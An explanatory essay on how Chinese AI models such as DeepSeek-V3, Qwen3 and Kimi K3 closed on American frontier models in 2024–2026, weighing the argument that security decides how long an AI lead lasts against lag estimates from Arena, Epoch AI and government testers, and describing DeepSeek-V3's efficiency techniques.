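# How Chinese AI models closed on American ones in 2024 and 2025, and what that shows about leads without theft

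## The claim that security decides how long an AI lead lasts

In 2024 and 2025 several Chinese companies released AI models that came within months of the best American ones. The best known are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Alibaba, the internet company that makes the Qwen models; and Moonshot AI, the start-up that makes the Kimi models. No public evidence shows that any of them stole an American model to do so. The gap has stayed narrow since. In June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

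According to a common view of the competition between the United States and China, an AI lead lasts about as long as the leader's security keeps its models and methods from a rival. Critics of this view cite DeepSeek, which caught up without any known theft. Defenders see the same events as a reason to guard the remaining lead more closely.

### Frontier models and how developers train them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when the American company OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it would be far from one now. Most frontier models are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code. The leading American developers keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have let anyone download many of theirs.

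Developers first split the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The American research organisation RAND (2024) estimates about four tokens for every three words. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens from those before it, and after each batch of errors an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this stage at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, owe much of their skill to post-training.

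Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, or internal numbers. Two run the token through the model and four work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, differs a good deal between developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

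### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A model's weights are the internal numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units. According to RAND, the weights of the largest models of 2024 filled a file terabytes in size. RAND says that running a model takes only this file, enough chips and the model's architecture, which is the layout the weights fit into. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Rebuilding the same model without the file means assembling the data, chips and methods again. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If a developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight, and there is no longer any reason to guard copies of it.

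Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models, such as a more economical architecture or a recipe for reinforcement learning. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains why they are harder to protect than weights. Weights are a huge file, so a developer can keep them on a few servers and watch for large transfers. A method is recorded in code and documents and remembered by everyone who works with it, and some of the most valuable methods can be explained in a short conversation. A stolen method can also be more useful than a stolen model, because it improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. According to the study, better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months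 between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold gain a year.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the advantage from any method is temporary. It ends when something better replaces the method or somebody else discovers it independently, and security can't prevent either.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the security claim its best-known form in June 2024, in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most human intellectual work, by about 2027. He argued that all the money they spent on it would be wasted if China could steal the model weights or the key methods. He completes the argument in a companion chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail".

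1. AI improves through more computing and through better methods. Aschenbrenner credits methods with at least half of the progress and puts their contribution to compute efficiency at half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold.
2. Until a couple of years before he wrote, companies published nearly everything, so anyone with enough money and chips could build a fairly good model. The leading companies have since stopped publishing.
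3. The published recipe, larger models trained on more internet text, will stop working because the text runs out. Aschenbrenner calls this the data wall. The leading companies were working on ways past it, among them reinforcement learning and training data that models write themselves.
4. A rival without the new methods falls behind, and extra computing does not rescue it.
5. The companies guard these methods badly. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with hardly any background checks, and a Chinese company could hire any of them.
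6. China will therefore take the methods, and later the weights, unless security improves first. Until then the American lead exists only on loan.

He acknowledges that GPT-4's weights were worth little to China in 2024. The weights worth stealing would be those of a future system that could itself do AI research. But the methods behind that system were already taking shape, so he argues that those secrets needed strong protection years before the weights did. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026.

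Aschenbrenner argues that Chinese companies would have the practical know-how to use a stolen recipe, even without the people who wrote it. Running a very large training job takes engineering skill that people learn only by doing it, but Chinese companies had already shown that they had this skill. He thinks the recipe itself could be explained in a one-hour call.

He thinks building capacity matters as well as security. He describes China's path to parity as to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms", and points out that over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He claims that stealing methods is the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

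Other writers disagree about how much security matters. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, stays close to Aschenbrenner's view in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. Even after DeepSeek's success, it held that the American advantage "hinges on" protecting breakthroughs from theft and sabotage, especially unreleased models that companies use internally. The American developer Anthropic instead attributes China's closeness to evasion of American export controls on chips and to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing both routes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts in *Why America Wins* that methods could ever separate the two countries by much, because they leak so easily, and expects American computing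 power to decide the outcome. If that is right, poor security would narrow the American lead but not end it.

### RAND's security levels

Calling a system secure means little without saying which attackers it can withstand. RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to a class of attacker. The figures for people and money describe the largest single operation in each class.

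| Level | Whom the system should stop | Scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic raids | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
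| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Defending against Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which China makes stealing AGI a national priority, would require SL5, RAND's top security level. The specification for SL5 includes eight independent layers of defence and storing weights on a network with no outside connection except while the model is serving users. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected companies to need help from the national security services to reach it. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (February 2024) that most of the leading companies stood between SL2 and SL3. This was an outsider's estimate, and it is now old. A first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in 2026.

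RAND's security levels describe what it takes to stop a given thief, but not how much time a company gains by stopping one. The claim that security decides how long a lead lasts needs further support on that point. RAND also lists distillation among its 38 methods of attack, alongside break-ins and bribery. A rival that distils a model gets only answers that the owner's service gave out, not the weights or the training recipe, so whether China "stole" its way to the frontier depends partly on whether distillation counts as theft.

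### What the claim predicts about a rival who steals nothing

If security preserves a lead, a rival that steals nothing should fall behind, as Aschenbrenner expected. In mid-2024 he judged Chinese models to be at best equal to those of second-tier American companies, citing Yi-Large, which had reached the level of GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4 came out. If secrets were properly guarded, he expected American companies to be years ahead, with an advantage in methods equivalent to a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

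If methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage in methods represents two years of work and a hundredfold advantage four. The lag between the models, measured by how many months ago the leader's best model was only as good as the follower's is now, would be shorter, because the leader's computing also grows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put that growth at about fivefold a year, which multiplies with the threefold gain from methods to make fifteenfold. A rival with as many chips as the leader and a tenfold handicap in methods would then trail by log 10 / log 15 of a year, or about ten months. With a hundredfold handicap, it would trail by about twenty months. A rival with fewer chips than the leader would trail by more.

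A lag of some months is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner than it first appears, since the low end of his range implies a lag of less than a year. It is easier to test his prediction that China would be unable to get past the data wall without the secret methods, however many chips it bought.

### Two things called a lead

People use the word "lead" for two different quantities, and theft affects them differently.

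One is the time for which a particular model stays unmatched. It ends when a rival steals the model or the methods behind it, or when the rival builds something as good by itself, whichever happens first:

lead on one model = the shorter of (time until a useful theft, independent catch-up time)

Independent catch-up time is how long a rival needs to match the leader's model without stealing weights or secrets. Suppose the rival steals them three months after release and can use them immediately. If it would otherwise have needed 36 months to catch up, the theft shortens the lead by 33 months. If it would have needed seven, the theft shortens the lead by four months, and even perfect security could not have made the lead last longer than seven. The claim that security decides how long a lead lasts is therefore strongest when independent catch-up is slow.

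The other quantity is holding the lead, which means having the best model at each date, even if rivals match every model some months later. In an invented example, a leader releases a better model every six months, and a rival matches each one seven months after its release. The scores are on an arbitrary scale.

| Date | Leader's best model | Rival's best model |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 10 | below 10 |
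| July, year 1 | 20 | below 10 |
| August, year 1 | 20 | 10 |
| January, year 2 | 30 | 10 |
| February, year 2 | 30 | 20 |
| July, year 2 | 40 | 20 |
| August, year 2 | 40 | 30 |

The rival matches each of the leader's models seven months later, but as long as the leader keeps up its pace, the rival never has the best model or even ties for it. If the leader released nothing after July of year 2, the rival would catch up the following February.

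Aschenbrenner rejected the argument that America could lose its secrets and still stay just ahead by moving faster. He wrote that a lead of one or two months leaves no room to slow down, while a lead of one or two years would let the leader spend, say, an extra six months making a dangerous system safe. He also feared that even the longer lead could be lost, because a rival that stole a model able to automate AI research might use it with less caution and overtake the leader.

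### The models and their dates

Nine models mark the stages of the catch-up. Two American models set the standard, and the other seven are Chinese and open-weight. Several of the Chinese models use a mixture of experts, a design that saves computing by passing each token through only a small part of the weights. The largest is Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. It launched on 16 July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3*, 2026), and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026).

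| Release | Model | Developer | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | The leading model of its day; closed |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | Mixture of experts |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | First widely available reasoning model; closed |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Mixture of experts; the base for R1 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Reasoning model |
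| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | Family of models in many sizes, with a reasoning mode |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | Mixture of experts with about a trillion weights |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | Successor to the V3 series |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion weights |

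## How large the gap was and how it is measured

In May 2024 the best Chinese model had only just caught up with GPT-4, which was by then fourteen months old. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 overtook an American model that had been out for four months. Since then, each new best Chinese model has come out roughly four to eight months after the American model it matched. These lags come from scores by the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into a single scale.

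The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. In early 2026, votes by ordinary users put Chinese and American models almost level, but in April of that year American government testers found DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind the leading American models.

### Votes on Arena

Arena is a public website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two models without knowing which is which, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A has the rating R_A and model B has R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

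P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, uses these ratings to compare the best American and Chinese models. In February 2025, OpenAI's o1 was rated 1,405 and DeepSeek-R1 1,400, a five-point gap that means o1 should win 50.7% of the votes between them. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464. With that 39-point lead, the American model should win 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, of the votes. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points, which means it should have won about 73% of the votes.

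Stanford HAI also expresses the 39 points as a lead of 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. Readers can learn very little from this widely repeated figure, because the scale has no natural zero. The formula uses only the differences between ratings. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would become 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the lead would become 8.4%. The American model would still win 56% of votes in each case.

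Stanford HAI concludes from these ratings that the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. But the ratings of American companies have also moved closer to one another. The top four models were spread over about 97 points in the 2025 edition of the index, and over fewer than 25 by March 2026. Part of China's apparent catch-up is therefore a general narrowing among the top models on one leaderboard.

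The leaderboard itself may also be biased. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that developers can privately test or swap variants of a model, which skews the comparison. They also found that training on more Arena-style conversations raises a model's score on tests derived from Arena. So a high rating may partly mean that the developer has learned what Arena's voters like.

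### Epoch's lag in months

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones, then finds the capability score that best explains each AI model's results. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

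To turn scores into months, Epoch works as follows.

1. For each country, it lists every model that had the country's highest score when it came out. It drops the first model on each list, because the data start in January 2023 and those two were probably not at the true frontier.
2. For a given day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model available.
3. It looks for the last time the leading American model was no better than that. Two scores within one point of each other count as equal.
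4. It records the time that has passed, and repeats the steps for every day on which both countries have a score.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. American models led the index throughout, including in early 2025, when R1 briefly drew level on Arena.

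For example, DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and scored 139.33. OpenAI's o1, available to developers from 17 December 2024, scored 142.28, and that difference of nearly three points is well outside the tolerance. But R1 had passed the previous American leader, o1-mini, which scored 136.44 and was released on 12 September 2024. R1's lag is therefore the time between o1-mini's release and its own, which is 130 days, or a little over four months.

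The gap can also be counted from the date an American model first surpassed R1's level. That was 17 December, only 34 days before R1's release. Epoch's wording is consistent with this method, but its four-month minimum is not, so it must be counting from the release of the matched model. Anyone who wants to make the gap look small can reasonably say that R1 arrived five weeks after o1 and fell slightly short of it.

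The one-point tolerance also affects the measured lag. DeepSeek's 28 May 2025 update to R1 scored 141.75, half a point below o1. Because the tolerance counts the two as equal, the lag is 5.3 months. It would be 8.5 months without the tolerance, since the matched model would again be o1-mini.

Epoch AI has since revised its scores and extended them to 1 September 2026. Applying the same rule to the revised scores gives these lags for some of the Chinese models that set a national record.

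| Chinese model | Released | Score | American model it matched | Lag at release | Points behind the leader that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 6.2 months | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini (September 2024) | 4.3 months | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, July version | July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 3.8 months | 2.7 |
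| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 (April 2025) | 6.7 months | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro (June 2025) | 7.6 months | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 6.4 months | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 6.0 months | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 5.3 months | 5.2 |

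The lag is shortest on the day a model sets a new Chinese record and grows until the next record, so Epoch's daily average is higher than most of the figures in this column. Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model on 1 September 2026, when its lag had grown to 6.8 months.

The gap narrowed most between May 2024 and January 2025, when the lag fell from 14 months to about four. It stayed there until the summer of 2025, then grew to nearly eight months by January 2026. It has slowly shortened since then. Kimi K3 trailed by a month more than R1 had a year and a half earlier.

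The last column complicates this account, because DeepSeek-V2 was only 3.0 points behind the American leader when it came out in May 2024. That was closer than Kimi K3 was in 2026, even though Chinese models trailed by over a year at the time of DeepSeek-V2's release. The same gap in points now represents less time because scores are rising faster. Epoch finds that the leading score rose by about six points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by about 14 points a year afterwards. A five-point gap took ten months to close at the old pace and takes a little over four at the new one. Part of the fall in months is therefore due to faster progress at the frontier rather than a smaller difference in ability.

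All these scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which includes the scores of leading American models from December 2025 to March 2026. The estimated lag also depends on how these margins are treated. A related Epoch study covers open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, from January to late May 2026. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months on this generous test, and six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright.

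### CAISI's tests

The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Where Epoch mostly gathers public results, CAISI runs the models itself. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, by CAISI (2026), uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for examinations. Each model i has a capability θ_i and each task j has a difficulty δ_j. The probability that the model solves the task is

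p = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit the full record of successes and failures, then sets the scale so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure).

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 1,260. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds (3^(460/200)). GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and nearly 60% of the time on one that V4 solves 10% of the time. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, and that American models in general lead Chinese ones by about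 eight months.

Behind the single score lies a very uneven set of results.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
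| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

On six of the nine tests V4 was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. On the other three it trailed by more than 30.

CAISI had seen a similar pattern before. Its first study of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek-V3.1. Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and it beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40% against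 GPT-5's 73.5%.

### Why the measures disagree

Developers choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model properly, so it does not dispute the scores themselves. But V4 looked weaker on tests that DeepSeek had left out, and the lag was eight months on CAISI's selection of tests, compared with two months on DeepSeek's.

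A developer can also prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, because the questions and others like them are widely available online. Two of the three tests on which V4 fell far behind, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, use tasks that have never been fully public. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks it plausible that developers of open-weight models train harder for public benchmarks.

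Another explanation is that the tests involve different kinds of work. Answering a question takes one step, while an agent task, such as repairing a program or breaking into a simulated computer, takes many steps with tools, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Knowledge and mathematics tests also have a ceiling, so two models that both score above 95% may differ a great deal on harder problems. Votes on Arena are even further from agent work, since a visitor who asks for a recipe or a short explanation may get an excellent answer from any of the top models.

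CAISI's table helps somewhat to separate the two explanations. SWE-Bench Verified is an agent task with public questions, and V4 trailed by only seven points there. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles that involve no long agent work, but the set was not public, and V4 trailed by 33 points. This suggests that unfamiliar questions hurt V4 more than agent work did. The hacking test is evidence against this, because CAISI built it from challenges on a public training platform and V4 did worst of all on it. There are too few tests to decide between the two explanations.

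CAISI's choices are also open to objection. It gives equal weight to each of five domains, and two, hacking and abstract reasoning, contain a single test each. As a result, half of the total weight rests on the three tests where V4 did badly. CAISI estimated the hacking score from only part of the test, and it capped how much text models could process in agent tasks, which may lower the score of a model that works at greater length. Outsiders can't rerun the non-public tests. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the answer. When CAISI published the 2025 study, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

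But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. Epoch, which is not part of the government and uses different tests, found almost the same lag. It scored V4 Pro at 149.2, within a point of GPT-5's 150, which implies a lag of 8.5 months. The eight-month estimate looks solid for V4 Pro but is less reliable for China as a whole, because Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4. Epoch scored that model nearly two points higher, which implies a lag about two months shorter.

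### The dispute over Kimi K3

Within days of Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, some American analysts were saying that Chinese AI had caught up with American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that the gap, usually estimated at six to eight months, had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) uses the same phrase throughout its account of the alarm in Silicon Valley.

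The evidence for the size of the gap comes largely from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently and combines the results into an index. Kimi K3 came third on it, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was 49 days older than K3 and Fable 5 was 37 days older, so K3 was about six weeks behind the leading American models on this index. K3 also came first in Arena's separate ranking for building web pages. Some American observers attribute part of its strength to distillation.

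In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reviewed this evidence and concluded that they had not. Moonshot had published 35 benchmark results for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of these benchmarks tested vision or agent skills. None tested hacking, biology or work with very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. The Artificial Analysis index is similarly selective, giving 58% of its weight to agent work and short coding problems, and scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. scaling01 estimated from early results that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind overall, and Epoch's later score for the model supports the upper end of that range.

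*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, covers only hacking. One of its two tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in this field a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine. The strongest American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

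The other test is to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) contrasts this assessment with Moonshot's claim that K3 is comparable to the best American models. The results refute parity in hacking, but they don't settle whether K3 is comparable overall. UK AISI and CAISI call them preliminary, and Chinese models had done badly at hacking in every earlier CAISI study. Fedasiuk's estimate of "weeks" holds for coding and other everyday tasks, but five months is the better estimate across a broad range of skills.

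### Estimates from autumn 2026

The most optimistic recent figures for China come from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it put the performance gap at 10% to 15% on average over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the figure had fallen to about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. These percentages measure differences in performance and don't convert into months, because a few per cent may represent a few weeks of progress on one test and most of a year on another.

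China Daily also quotes two Chinese experts. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the lag at two to three months, about one generation of models, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, which fits the CAISI results well.

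Other observers expect the lag to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under American restrictions. Epoch's scores of 1 September predate V4.1 Flash, so they can't confirm either the October figures or the November forecast.

### Unreleased American models

Every measure so far compares models that outsiders can test. American companies sometimes delay releasing their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons, so Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the true gap.

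Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of the size of the problem. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, but its staff had been able to use a version since 24 February. Epoch had no score for it, but scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures to a score of about 161 points, with a range from 158 to 166. The first model with a published Epoch score at that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. If the conversion is right and the February version was as good as the April one, Anthropic was using a model two months ahead of anything on Epoch's list.

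A stronger unreleased model would not change Kimi K3's lag of 5.3 months, because that lag is measured from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex, a model that K3 had matched. The lag would be longer if OpenAI had finished GPT-5.3 Codex well before releasing it. A six-week delay, like the one between Mythos Preview's first use by staff and its launch, would raise it to almost seven months. But Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before July, so only the difference between the two delays should count. scaling01 suspects that American companies test for safety more thoroughly and that this might add about a month.

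Hidden models matter more for independent catch-up time, which is measured from the leader's best model to the day a rival equals it. Chinese models had not yet equalled Mythos Preview when K3 came out. By extending the trend lines of July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would reach 161 points in late December 2026 and that Chinese models as a whole, whose trend was slower, would reach it in March 2027. Those dates are eight and a half and eleven months after the launch of Mythos Preview, or about ten and twelve months after Anthropic's staff first had it.

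## How DeepSeek-V3 came close to the frontier with less computing

DeepSeek trained V3, which it released in December 2024, with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the six-month-old American model that V3 matched, took eight times as many. DeepSeek reduced the computing it needed through engineering improvements, most of which it described publicly. But the computing needed to reach a given level of ability was falling several-fold a year across the industry, and V3 appears to be at the fast end of that trend.

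The technical report by DeepSeek (2024) compares V3 with two leading American models of the time. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Skill | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | GPT-4o (May 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 75.9 | 78.0 | 72.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 65.0 | 49.9 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 24.9 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
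| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 42.0 | 50.8 | 38.8 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 90.2 | 78.3 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 16.0 | 9.3 |

V3 was far ahead in mathematics, probably in part because DeepSeek trained it on answers from an internal version of its reasoning model, R1. Claude did better on science questions and tasks involving real software, and both American models recalled more facts.

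### A model that uses a twentieth of itself at a time

V3 is an enlarged version of DeepSeek-V2, which came out in May 2024. V2 had 236 billion parameters and used 21 billion of them for each token, while V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. DeepSeek had already tried V3's two main ideas, mixture of experts and a compressed attention memory, in V2.

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets the current token draw on earlier ones, and a feed-forward network processes the result. An ordinary (dense) model uses every weight to process every token. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward network with 257 small ones called experts.

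1. A small router gives 256 of the experts a score for how well they suit the token.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. The remaining expert processes every token.
3. The layer adds up the nine results, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as many operations per token as V3, but it would probably also be better, so that figure overstates the saving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that the saving is about twofold when compared with a dense model of equal ability. DeepSeek's own comparison suggests a larger saving. Before post-training, V3 beat Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's tests, although Llama uses 11 times as many parameters per token.

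If the router in a mixture-of-experts model sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts fall behind while the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After each training step, this number was lowered slightly if the expert had too much work and raised slightly if it had too little. The number affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their results count. On a trial model with 229 billion parameters, the change raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 74.5% but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by a point.

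DeepSeek also tried to get more out of each piece of text. V3 predicted the next token and used an extra module to predict the one after it, so it learned from two predictions at each position in the text. In a trial at the same scale, this multi-token prediction raised the score on a programming test from 44.5% to 53.7%, with small gains or losses on most other tests. Whoever runs the finished model can remove the extra module or keep it to produce text faster.

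### A compressed memory of earlier text

To use attention, a model has to store information about every token it has read. This is normally two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each attention head. The heads are parallel units that detect different patterns in the text. V3 has 128 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each list, so an ordinary design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

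For each token, V3's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed list of 512 numbers in each layer, from which it can recompute the keys and values, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would take up about 9 gigabytes in V3 and 512 gigabytes in the ordinary design, while one of DeepSeek's chips has 80 gigabytes of memory. The saving depends on which older design V3 is compared with, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts it at up to 93.3%.

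This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, and does little to explain the low cost of pretraining.

### Getting more from restricted chips

DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips than the H100 sold elsewhere, to comply with the 2022 American export rules. Two of DeepSeek's techniques let these chips do the same number of operations in less time.

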